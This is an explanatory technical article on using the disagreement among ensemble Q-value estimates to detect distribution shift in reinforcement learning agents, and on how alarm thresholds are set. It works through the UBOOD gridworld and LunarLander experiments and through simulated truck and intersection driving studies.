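# Ensemble Q-value spread as a signal of distribution shift, and how the alarm threshold is chosen

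## Ensembles of Q-values, their spread, and what a threshold does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many agents estimate a number for each available action, called the action value or Q-value, and choose the action with the highest one. A trained agent produces Q-values even in situations unlike any in its training, and a Q-value alone doesn't show how much experience, if any, it is based on.

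Ensemble Q-value spread is one way to tell whether a situation resembles those the agent met in training. The designer trains several estimators of the same Q-values, which are the members of the ensemble, and measures how much they disagree about the current situation. Low disagreement suggests that the situation is like those in training (in-distribution), and high disagreement suggests that it is not (out-of-distribution, or OOD). OOD situations arise when the world changes after training or when the agent goes somewhere new, and this change is called distribution shift. To turn the disagreement into an alarm, someone must pick a threshold above which the system can warn a person, ask for help or fall back on a preset cautious action.

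### Q-learning

At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (for a car, perhaps its own speed and the positions of the vehicles around it), takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and arrives in a new state $s_{t+1}$. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, and one run from start to finish is a rollout or episode. The agent's task is to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

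$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning, an algorithm that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, begins with a guess at all these values and corrects one of them after every step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, y_t, \qquad y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s_{t+1},b)$$

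Here $y_t$ is the target, $b$ ranges over the actions available in the next state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. Suppose the current estimate is 8, the agent receives a reward of 1, the highest estimate in the next state is 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and with $\alpha$ at 0.1 the estimate moves from 8 to 8.2. The agent observed only the reward of 1, and the remaining 9 comes from another estimate, which may also be wrong.

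When there are too many states for a table, a neural network produces the Q-values, and the standard design is the deep Q-network (DQN). Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, describe two techniques that stabilize its training. The network learns from stored past transitions as well as the latest one, and its targets come from a target network, an older copy of itself that stays fixed between updates. In their Atari experiments, they updated the copy every 10,000 steps. Other agents use one network for the policy and another, called a critic, to estimate the Q-values. An ensemble of critics works on the same principle as an ensemble of DQNs.

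### Making the members differ

Five networks trained from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order would end up identical, so designers have to make them differ. There are three common ways to do this, and designers often combine them.

The simplest way to make the ensemble members differ is to start each one from different random weights. Many settings of a network's weights fit the same data, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights. Two networks can therefore agree on every training example and still extrapolate differently.

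Another way to make ensemble members differ is to train each on different data. The idea comes from the bootstrap, a statistical method for estimating uncertainty by resampling the dataset many times, computing the estimate on each resample, and measuring how much the results vary. (Reinforcement-learning researchers also use "bootstrapping" to mean learning from one's own later estimates.) In bootstrapped DQN, Osband and colleagues attached several output heads to one shared network, with each head serving as a member. Every stored transition carries a mask, a string of zeros and ones that determines which heads learn from it. If each entry is 1 with probability 0.5, each head trains on about half the data. Sharing the lower layers saves computation but makes the heads somewhat less diverse.

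On Atari, the agents performed about equally well whatever the masking probability, so Osband and colleagues (2016) set it to 1 and trained all ten heads on all the data. The heads still learned quite distinct policies. The researchers suggested that this was because the heads had different starting weights and separate target networks, and because Atari games are deterministic, which leaves no noise for resampling to vary. On a small regression problem with noisy data, however, training each member on different data was essential. They also warned that random starting weights alone will not maintain enough diversity in every setting. They used the heads for exploration, with the agent picking one at random and following it for a whole episode, but they noted that a measure of the heads' disagreement could be crucial where a poorly understood action is dangerous.

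The remaining tool adds a fixed random network to each member. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it to repair a gap in the bootstrap. Imagine an agent that has never yet seen a reward. Every resample of its data contains only zeros, so every member may learn to predict zero for all states, including states that the agent has never visited. The members then agree everywhere, on no evidence. With the fixed network, which supplies what the paper calls a prior function, member $k$ instead outputs

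$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a),$$

a sum that Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, use for a simulated driving agent. Training adjusts the network $f_k$ and leaves the random network $p_k$ alone. Where there is data, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$, so that the sum fits. Elsewhere nothing has taught it to compensate, and each member's output keeps a trace of its own random function. The factor $\beta$ sets how large that trace is. For linear models with Gaussian noise, and with suitable noise added to the data, this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the range of answers that the data and the prior assumptions leave open. No such proof covers deep networks.

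The choice of targets matters as much as any of these tools. Suppose an agent always moves from state A to state B without reward, and five members put the value of B at 14, 6, 11, 3 and 9. With a discount of 0.99 and a separate target for each member, training moves their values for A towards 13.9, 5.9, 10.9, 3.0 and 8.9, so their disagreement about B carries over to A. If all five instead learn towards the average, their values for A converge on 8.5 and the disagreement disappears. The 2018 paper by Osband and colleagues proves a similar result for methods that fit a probability distribution to an independent target by squared error. The fitted distribution shrinks to a single point, however uncertain the target was. Both bootstrapped DQN and the version with priors use separate targets to avoid this problem.

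### What the spread is meant to measure

All the alarms rest on the hypothesis that training pulls the members together where there was data and leaves them apart elsewhere. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that members produce similar values where data is rich and diverse values where it is scarce. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built their detector on an older result by Cazhaow Qazaz, who showed for certain regression models and neural networks that uncertainty from lack of data is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. Members can still agree on something new, since they can share the same mistake.

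Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more data would not remove. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with the task of predicting how far cars on a motorway travel in a given time. If the data omit the cars' speeds, the distances vary in a way that further observations cannot explain, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the data include speed but every car so far drove equally fast, the uncertainty about a faster car is epistemic, because observing some faster cars would resolve it.

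An OOD alarm needs the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which more data can reduce. Ordinary Q-value members estimate an average return, so in principle their spread shrinks as data accumulates, even when individual outcomes stay random. With limited data, though, random returns also widen the spread, so a familiar but noisy state can look less familiar than it is. If the return from a state is either 0 or 20 with equal chance, its standard deviation is 10. Estimates from members that each average 25 independent outcomes will have a standard deviation of about 2, compared with about 0.1 if each member averages 10,000.

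*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier method for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Each ensemble member predicts the quantiles of the return distribution instead of only its average. The variance between members at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles, estimates the epistemic part. The variance of the members' average distribution estimates the aleatoric part. The work was prompted by the noisy TV problem, in which an agent that seeks out whatever it cannot predict may watch a screen of static indefinitely. A detector that confuses noise with novelty would also raise its alarm at the static.

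Whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where the data comes from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two locations. All the training data comes from location 0, where the labels are coin flips. The label at location 1 is a hidden bit. No amount of data from location 0 reduces the uncertainty about that bit, but a single observation at location 1 removes it. Similarly, an agent facing a shift may learn nothing about the new situations from longer training in the old ones.

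Young also argues that ensemble disagreement follows the training procedure more than epistemic uncertainty. When the training objective fully determines the right prediction, members converge on it and their disagreement vanishes, even if real uncertainty remains. When members instead fit one fixed dataset exactly, their variance at a new input $x_\star$ is $\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is now the scale of the random starting weights and $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the input that lies outside the directions the training inputs cover. The second factor helps an OOD detector because it is zero for inputs that the training data covers and grows as an input departs from them. However, doubling $\alpha$ doubles the standard deviation even though the input is no less familiar. Spread measured this way can therefore rank situations by unfamiliarity, but it has no natural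 unit.

### Five members and a threshold

Suppose five members estimate the value of the action that an agent is about to take. For a familiar observation they give 10.1, 9.8, 10.0, 10.3 and 9.8, and for an unfamiliar one 14, 6, 11, 3 and 9. The usual measures of spread are the variance and its square root, the standard deviation. For $K$ members with mean $\bar Q$,

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(Q_k - \bar Q\right)^2.$$

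The familiar observation has a mean of 10.0, a variance of 0.036 and a standard deviation of about 0.19. The unfamiliar one has a mean of 8.6, a variance of 14.64 and a standard deviation of about 3.8. (Some designers divide the standard deviation by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation.) A standard deviation threshold of 0.5, 1 or 3 would separate the two observations correctly.

With more observations the choice stops being free. Here are ten invented standard deviations from familiar observations:

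0.1, 0.15, 0.19, 0.25, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.1, 1.6

and ten from unfamiliar ones:

0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.7, 3.1, 3.8, 4.5, 6.0

The ranges of ensemble spread for in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) cases overlap, so every threshold misclassifies some cases. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution cases above the threshold, and the miss rate is the share of OOD cases below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

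| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 30% | 0% | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 20% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 0% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of OOD cases that set off an alarm, or one minus the miss rate. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. Here F1 is highest at the lowest threshold, even though that threshold would stop the robot in 30% of ordinary situations, which few people would accept. F1 also depends on the mix of cases in the test. If the test had 1,000 familiar observations and ten unfamiliar ones, a threshold of 1.0 with the same error rates would produce 200 false alarms and 8 correct ones, and F1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.07.

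The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per time step or per rollout. If an alarm goes off wrongly in 1% of time steps and the errors are independent, it will go off at least once in 63% of normal 100-step rollouts. Successive observations resemble each other, so the real figure is usually lower.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD cases caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies over its whole range. AUROC equals the chance that a random OOD case scores higher than a random in-distribution case, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the example, the unfamiliar observation has the larger spread in 94 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94.

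That figure reflects only the order of the scores. If all twenty spreads were multiplied by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.94, but a threshold of 1.0 would flag every observation. Spreads do differ in scale in practice, because Q-values are in units of reward and reward scales vary between tasks. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for learning from fixed datasets, rescales its ensemble's spread for this reason. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that even a perfect AUROC means only that at least one faultless threshold exists. Finding that threshold may require OOD examples, which the designer lacks.

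Their experiments measured the gap on image classifiers. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and scored its inputs with ODIN, an established OOD detector. On unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.99 for tinyImageNet, 0.98 for LSUN and 0.90 for photographs of house numbers. With a single threshold set to give 5% false alarms on familiar images, ODIN missed 4% of tinyImageNet, 11% of LSUN and 51% of the house numbers. At the same false-alarm rate, a second detector, SNGP, missed 14% of tinyImageNet, 5% of LSUN and 5% of the house numbers, so the hardest set for ODIN was among the easiest for SNGP. The familiar images were enough to set the false-alarm rate exactly, but not to predict these miss rates.

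The main difficulty in setting an alarm for distribution shift is that the training data contains, by definition, no out-of-distribution (OOD) samples, as Sedlmeier and colleagues (2020) note. A designer can hold back some normal data, measure its spread and choose a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, but the miss rate depends on situations that nobody has recorded. Substitute examples help only as far as they resemble what eventually happens. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of leading image detectors can change with the set of OOD images used to tune them. Their remedy is to hide some categories of the training images from the network, retrain it, and tune the detector on the hidden categories. The results were generally comparable to tuning on a benchmark's hand-picked OOD set. For an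 agent, the designer would withhold some training situations and train extra agents without them, but this takes more computing time and the designer would still have to guess which situations to withhold.

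## Gridworld and LunarLander: a threshold computed from the training data

Sedlmeier and colleagues, mostly at LMU Munich, describe the method in two papers. The 2019 paper tests whether the Q-values in an agent's ensemble are more spread out in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. The 2020 paper adds a threshold computed from the training data alone.

### The mirrored gridworld

The 2019 experiment uses a gridworld, a simulated world of square cells, 12 wide and 4 high. A wall with gaps divides it into two halves. In training, the agent started at a random cell in the left half and had to reach a random goal cell in the right half by moving up, down, left or right. It lost 1 point for each step and earned 100 for reaching the goal. To create an unfamiliar situation, the researchers swapped the sides, starting the agent on the right and placing the goal on the left. Every state was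 then new to the agent, because the goal had never been on the left in training.

They compared ten-head ensembles, with and without random priors, with Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, passes the same input through the network several times and uses the variance of the outputs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They tried ordinary dropout, which kept each unit active with probability 0.95, and concrete dropout, which learns a separate rate for each layer, with ten passes for each. Every network had two hidden layers of 64 units. The ensemble heads shared these layers, and each head learned from about a fifth of the transitions.

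Over 10,000 training episodes, the ensembles' variance fell in the training world and stayed higher in the mirrored one. Random priors widened the gap. With dropout, variance in the training world sometimes rose during training, and at some stages it exceeded that in the mirrored world. A threshold on dropout variance would therefore have worked only at some points in training.

These results compare averages over whole episodes and 30 runs. An alarm has to classify individual steps, and the values for many steps can overlap even when the averages are far apart. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggested setting a threshold from the lower values seen in training, but had not yet computed one.

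### UBOOD and its threshold

The 2020 paper calls its method UBOOD, for uncertainty-based out-of-distribution classification. It draws the line between familiar and unfamiliar by what the agent trained on. The set $\mathbb{I}$ contains every state-action pair used in training, and $\mathbb{O}$ contains all the others. If $U(s,a)$ is the epistemic uncertainty of a pair, the method assumes that

$$U(\mathbb{O}) > U(\mathbb{I}).$$

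The threshold $c$ is the average uncertainty over the training samples plus one standard deviation:

$$c = \bar U + \sigma(U), \qquad \bar U = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{I}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathbb{I}} U(s,a).$$

Here $U(s,a)$ is the variance of the ten heads' estimates for one state and action, and $\sigma(U)$ is the standard deviation of those variances across the training samples. The designer can recompute $c$ as training proceeds. Sedlmeier and colleagues call the rule "a viable first solution" and expect others to find better ones.

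For example, the ten invented familiar observations in the previous section have variances (squared standard deviations) from 0.01 to 2.56. The variances have a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.77, which add up to a threshold $c$ of 1.26. One of the ten familiar observations has a variance above $c$, and two of the ten unfamiliar ones have variances below it.

The rule improves on a fixed threshold by adapting to the scale of the rewards. If every Q-value were ten times larger, the variances and the threshold would all be 100 times larger, and the same observations would set off the alarm. But the result depends on how the designer measures spread. Applying the rule to the ten standard deviations instead of the variances gives a threshold of 0.99, and two familiar observations exceed it instead of one, which doubles the false-alarm rate.

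### Moving the goal and the landing pad

To test UBOOD, the group built two environments that they could change gradually. The first was the gridworld again. Training used only configuration 0, with the start in columns 0 to 4 and the goal in columns 7 to 11. Each later configuration moved the start range one column to the right and the goal range one column to the left.

| Configuration | Start columns | Goal columns | Share of goal columns also used in training |
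|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | 0–4 | 7–11 | 100% |
| 1 | 1–5 | 6–10 | 80% |
| 2 | 2–6 | 5–9 | 60% |
| 3 | 3–7 | 4–8 | 40% |
| 4 | 4–8 | 3–7 | 20% |
| 5 | 5–9 | 2–6 | 0% |
| 6 | 6–10 | 1–5 | 0% |
| 7 | 7–11 | 0–4 | 0% |

The second environment was a modified version of LunarLander, a simulated task in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The pad is fixed in the original, but the group varied its position and added its coordinates to the agent's observations. In training the pad was in the upper left of the scene, and configurations 1 to 5 moved it step by step towards the lower right.

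The ensembles again had ten heads on two shared layers, with or without priors. Each head was trained on either 70% or all of the transitions. The dropout networks used concrete dropout with 40 or 80 passes. The researchers counted every sample from configuration 0 as in-distribution and every sample from the other configurations as OOD, then measured F1.

| Method | F1 in the gridworld | F1 in LunarLander |
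|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The ensembles' F1 generally rose as the shift from the training environment grew. In the gridworld it was lowest in configuration 1 and reached 0.958 in configuration 5. The best LunarLander result came from an ensemble with priors, in configuration 5. Dropout's scores had no visible relation to the size of the shift.

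Some of the ensembles' improvement in the gridworld may come from the labels. In configuration 1, four in five goal columns were also used in training, so the agent had already trained on many of the states labelled OOD. These states are in-distribution by UBOOD's own definition, but a detector that correctly classified them as such would score lower. The goals are all new only from configuration 5 onwards, which is where F1 peaked.

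The group also compared uncertainty with the agent's return. With the ensembles, configurations with more uncertainty had lower returns in both environments. With dropout, uncertainty in the gridworld fell sharply between configurations 2 and 3 even though the return also fell. For someone who wants a warning of failure, this comparison is more useful evidence than F1. But it uses averages over 30 runs in each configuration, so we can't tell from it whether a high spread at a particular moment predicts a bad landing.

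### How many false alarms the rule allows

A threshold one standard deviation above the mean will flag some of the training samples, about 16% of them if the variances are normally distributed. At that rate, an ordinary 50-step episode would contain about eight false alarms on average. If the steps were independent, the chance of an episode with no false alarms would be $0.84^{50}$, or roughly 1 in 6,100.

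Successive steps resemble each other, though, so false alarms come in runs. If the spread stayed on the same side of the threshold for ten steps at a time, a 50-step episode would amount to five independent draws, and 58% of episodes would contain a false alarm. If it stayed on the same side for the whole episode, only 16% would contain one, but the alarm would sound at all 50 steps of those episodes. In every case, the average is eight false alarms per episode. The per-step rate is therefore enough to predict how much of the time an alarm will be on, but if a system hands over control at the first alarm, its designer has to run whole episodes and count how many contain a false alarm.

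The 16% figure assumes that the variances are normally distributed, which cannot be exactly true because variances are never negative. If the ten heads' estimates were normal with the same true spread everywhere, their variances would follow a chi-squared distribution and about 15% would exceed the threshold. The share can be much larger if the training states fall into two groups. For example, if 45% of them have one high variance and the rest have one low variance, the threshold lands between the groups and flags all 45%. Cantelli's inequality caps the share at one half for any distribution, and that is the only guarantee the rule has. Sedlmeier and colleagues mention modelling the uncertainty as a distribution with several peaks, which would help here. A designer can also avoid the problem by setting the threshold at a percentile of the variances on held-out in-distribution data, as conformal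 methods do.

Another reason to hold data back is that the heads were fitted to the training samples, so their spread may be lower on those samples than on new samples of the same kind. This matters little in the gridworld, where the 48 cells and 20 training goals allow fewer than 1,000 combinations of agent and goal positions, and 10,000 episodes can cover most of them. In LunarLander, positions and speeds vary continuously, so nearly every state in a new flight differs at least slightly from those the agent has seen, even without a distribution shift. The false-alarm rate on new flights could therefore be higher than on the training samples.

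### What F1 leaves out

The 2020 paper reports F1 scores without the false-alarm rates behind them. In terms of counts,

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of OOD samples flagged, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, point out that true negatives, here the familiar samples correctly left alone, do not enter the formula. Very different detectors can therefore get the same score. The table gives the two extremes for three of the ensembles' scores, assuming equal numbers of familiar and OOD samples.

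| F1 | OOD samples caught if there are no false alarms | False-alarm rate if there are no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.674 | 51% | 97% |
| 0.903 | 82% | 21% |
| 0.958 | 92% | 9% |

A detector that flagged every sample would score 0.667 on such a test, almost the same as the ensembles' lowest result. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of OOD samples caught and the share of familiar samples left alone, would give that detector 0.5, the same as guessing. The ensembles' high scores are much better evidence, because with equal numbers of OOD and familiar samples they leave little room for false alarms. A score of 0.958, for example, would rule out a false-alarm rate of 16%.

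But the numbers of familiar and shifted samples were probably unequal. The group collected samples from 30 episodes at a time, and longer episodes supply more samples. In the gridworld, each extra step subtracts a point from the return, so a lower average return usually means longer episodes, and returns fell as the shift grew. If the shifted episodes were five times as long as the familiar ones, flagging every sample would give an F1 of 0.91. Some of the rise in F1 from one configuration to the next could come from longer episodes.

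None of this explains the gap between ensembles and dropout, since both were given the same kind of test. With equal numbers of shifted and unshifted samples, an F1 of 0.020 means dropout caught only one or two of every hundred shifted samples.

### Ensembles against dropout

Sedlmeier and colleagues had half expected ordinary dropout to fail. The 2018 paper on random priors had argued that its variance does not shrink with more data, because the dropout rate sets the amount of randomness. Concrete dropout can adjust that rate, so they hoped it would do better, but it didn't. In the conference version of the 2020 paper, they cite earlier work on image classification that also found ensembles better. That work suggested that this was because switching off units weakens the network in each pass, and because the passes differ less from one another than separately trained ensemble members do.

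Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) reached a less favourable result for ensembles in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*. They added several uncertainty methods to DQN agents on three control tasks, including LunarLander. For the OOD test, they replaced the agent's observations with random noise. Measured by AUROC, ensembles and dropout detected the noise poorly. The ensembles' uncertainty also did not fall during training, although it had in the gridworld. Two other methods detected the noise well: deep kernel learning, which compares a state with learned reference points, and an evidential network, which estimates how dense the training data is around the state.

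The two results are hard to compare directly. Charpentier and colleagues used fully separate networks, trained them with a different loss function and tested them on pure noise, which is much further from the training data than a landing pad in a new place. They note that ensemble variance is not guaranteed to be meaningful for extreme inputs. An ensemble might therefore detect a moved pad but miss a broken sensor, even though one would expect the broken sensor to be easier to detect. The steady rise of F1 with the size of the shift in the Munich experiments may not hold for every kind of shift.

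Dropout remains in use because it requires only repeated passes through an existing network. *When to ASK* (2026) uses it to decide when a reinforcement-learning agent should consult a language model. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tests an option between dropout and a full ensemble, in which the ensemble members share most of their weights. Outside reinforcement learning, this method gave better uncertainty estimates than Monte Carlo dropout and matched full ensembles with far fewer parameters.

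### Is an untrained state always an uncertain one?

UBOOD bases its main assumption on the inverse relation between uncertainty and data density, citing Qazaz's *Bayesian error bars for regression* (1996). Qazaz had worked on the derivation a year earlier with Williams and others, in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*. The models in that paper are weighted sums of fixed functions of the input, with fitted weights. The paper derives the inverse relation for the variance in the prediction that comes from not knowing the weights exactly, and checks it on small neural networks, one with only two hidden units.

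Williams and colleagues warn that the relation holds "at best" in regions of high data density, whereas an OOD detector has to work where there is little or no data. The same paper also shows that these models' uncertainty does stay high far from the data, which is closer to what UBOOD needs. Each data point lowers the variance in its own neighbourhood, and an input that the model's prior assumptions treat as unrelated to every training point keeps the variance it had before training. Whether an input counts as far from the data therefore depends on those assumptions as well as on distance. The paper describes an exception for models that assume equal noise everywhere, where a single isolated data point can make the model highly confident in the area around it. By the same mechanism, a detector could treat a region that the agent visited only once as familiar.

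Unlike these models, a Q-network has training targets that move, because they come from its own estimates, and it learns its internal features instead of using fixed ones. In UBOOD, all ten heads also take the same 64 learned features as input. If the shared layers produce the same features for an unfamiliar state as for a familiar one, the spread of the ten trained heads will be the same for both states. Random priors reduce this problem somewhat because they process the input separately, so their outputs can differ between the two states even when the shared features do not. That may be why they helped. Larger networks could have a separate problem, as *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes a collapse of epistemic uncertainty in ensembles of large models.

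Even a perfect detector of untrained states would raise some unnecessary alarms, because neural networks can generalise. An agent that has learned to land on many pads may also land well on one a little further to the right. UBOOD would count that state as OOD, correctly by its own definition, even if the agent could handle it. Sedlmeier and colleagues recognise the problem and say that telling remembered situations from successful generalisation could be a "huge benefit" where safety matters. Their environments were also deterministic, so the experiments did not test whether random outcomes would widen the spread in familiar states.

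### Counting votes instead of comparing values

Sometimes the designer can see which action each member would choose but not its Q-values. For this case, Eilers, Schmoeller da Roza and Roscher (2022), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation with overlapping alternative Predictions*, proposed the action-count variance, which is the variance of the number of votes each action receives. If ten members choose among four moves and all vote for "up", the counts are 10, 0, 0 and 0, and their variance is 18.75. If the votes split 3, 3, 2 and 2, the variance is 0.25. Unlike with Q-value spread, a low value means disagreement.

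However, members also split their votes when two actions are equally good. For example, if the goal is diagonally above and to the right of an agent that can't move diagonally, "up" and "right" are equally good first moves. Five votes for each give a variance of 6.25, even though the situation is familiar from training. In the group's 10 by 10 gridworld, maps of the measure had streaks of false uncertainty along the diagonals leading to the goal.

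Q-values are much less sensitive to ties than votes are. If every ensemble member values both moves at about 90, tiny differences decide the votes, but the standard deviation of the values is still small. Members can also all prefer the same action while disagreeing widely about its value. This is a good reason to use the Q-values where they are available.

To correct for ties, the group computes the action-count variance for the actual scene and again with the unfamiliar obstacle replaced by a familiar one, then subtracts the first from the second. On a diagonal, both variances are 6.25, so the difference is zero. If a new obstacle splits a vote that would otherwise be unanimous, the difference is 18.75 − 6.25 = 12.5, which can be detected with a threshold.

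*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) measured the alarm's effect on collisions. The researchers placed one obstacle of an unknown type at every possible position and assumed that the agent would take another route whenever the alarm sounded. Without an alarm, the average probability of hitting the obstacle was 4.2%. An alarm based on the plain action-count variance reduced it to 0.39%, and the corrected version reduced it to 0.25%. The researchers tuned both alarms to a false-alarm rate of about 11% to make them comparable.

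That tuning used the unknown obstacles themselves, which a designer would not have in advance. The correction also depends on information about the unfamiliar object while the agent is running, because the object must be identified before the program can swap it for a familiar one. Eilers and colleagues simplified the problem by using a single known position for the new obstacle, and they left how to find a suitable familiar scene in more general cases to future work.

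## Simulated driving: a threshold read off normal test drives

In three studies of simulated traffic, Hoel and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology and the Volvo Group, overruled a vehicle's chosen action when the ensemble's members disagreed too much. In the first two studies, they ran the trained agent on new drives of the same kind as those in training, looked at the usual level of disagreement, and set the threshold by hand somewhat above it. UBOOD, by contrast, computes its threshold from the training samples.

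### The decision rule

The first study simulates a 16-metre truck and trailer on a one-way highway with three lanes and 25 cars. Once a second, the agent picks one of ten actions. Nine combine a small change of speed, or none, with staying in the lane or moving left or right, and the tenth is hard braking at 4 m/s². The agent earns up to 1 point per second for driving fast. It loses 10 points for a collision, for getting too close to another vehicle or for forcing another vehicle to brake sharply, and 1 point for each lane change. The ensemble has ten members with random priors, and each transition has a 50% chance of entering each member's training data.

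The measure of disagreement is the coefficient of variation:

$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\sigma(s,a)}{\bar Q(s,a)}.$$

The trained agent takes the action with the highest mean Q-value among those that pass the threshold:

$$\arg\max_a \bar Q(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_v(s,a) < c_v^{\text{safe}}.$$

If no action passes, the truck stays in its lane and brakes hard. This fallback needs no approval from the ensemble.

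The rule tests each action separately, so the agent can reject an unfamiliar manoeuvre and still choose the best of the familiar ones. A detector that classifies whole situations would have to call the fallback every time it flagged a situation as unfamiliar.

The researchers looked at the coefficient of variation of the chosen action's Q-value in 100 test drives. After about four million training steps it settled near 0.01, with little variation, so they set the threshold at 0.02. For example, a truck that earns 1 point per second forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, has a Q-value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. At that value, the standard deviation is normally about 1, and the threshold allows a standard deviation of up to 2.

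The 0.01 figure describes only the actions the agent chose, but the rule applies the threshold to all ten actions. The ensemble members' Q-values often differ more for actions the agent would not choose, so a threshold that rarely blocks the preferred action may block many alternatives, including some that would be useful in an emergency.

### A stopped car and a speeding car

In the training traffic, all cars drove in the same direction, and each had a desired speed between 15 and 35 m/s. Hoel and colleagues then tested the agent in scenes outside these conditions. With an oncoming vehicle, the coefficient of variation was always above 0.2, ten times the threshold.

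In the second scene, a car has stopped on the highway after an accident. The truck approaches in the same lane at 25 m/s from 300 m away, and slower vehicles in the middle lane prevent it from changing lanes. Its sensors reach 200 m, so the agent can't observe the stopped car for the first four seconds. An ordinary DQN agent brakes too late and crashes. At long range, the ensemble's mean Q-value is also highest for keeping the current speed, which would have led to a collision. But as soon as the stopped car comes within range, the coefficient of variation rises above 0.02 and the truck brakes hard. At 4 m/s², it needs about 78 m to stop from 25 m/s, well under the 200 m sensor range.

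In the third scene, a car comes up from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s while a slow vehicle blocks the truck's own lane. The DQN agent moves left to overtake, and the speeding car can't brake in time and hits the truck. The ensemble also gives its highest Q-values to the lane change, but with a coefficient of variation above 0.025, so the rule rejects it. Staying in the lane and braking gently has a coefficient of about 0.015, so the rule allows it. The truck waits, the speeding car goes by, the coefficient for changing lanes drops below 0.02, and the truck overtakes.

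With the speeding car, testing each action let the truck avoid a crash without using the fallback. But the margin for setting the threshold can be narrow. A threshold of 0.03, three times the normal level, might have let the truck change lanes into the speeding car's path.

These are individual scenes, so they give no miss rate. The study also doesn't report a false-alarm rate, because the researchers switched the rule off during the ordinary test drives. A better detector would not remove the fallback's own limits. Braking in the lane helps when a stopped car is ahead, but it doesn't get the truck out of the way of an oncoming car.

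### Crossing traffic

*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) applied the same rule to a car crossing an intersection and measured how many collisions it prevented. One to four other vehicles approach on the crossing road. A quarter of them stop, and the rest drive through regardless of what the agent does. The agent decides four times a second whether to go, give way or follow one of the other vehicles. It gets 1 point for reaching the other side, loses 1 for a collision, and gets a small penalty for jerky driving. The fallback is to give way with up to 10 m/s² of braking, twice the usual limit.

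In training, the other vehicles' desired speeds were between 8 and 12 m/s. In test drives with the same range of speeds, the coefficient of variation of the chosen action averaged about 0.04, and its 99th percentile was 0.15. The researchers set the threshold at 0.2.

Without the rule, the trained agent still collided occasionally in these normal drives. In one case it braked too late, and the coefficient of variation rose sharply during the mistake. With the rule switched on, it braked in time, and there were no collisions in any of the test drives. Hoel and colleagues attribute the collisions to rare events, on which the ensemble members had too little training to agree. The alarm therefore responds to a lack of data even when the situation is technically in-distribution.

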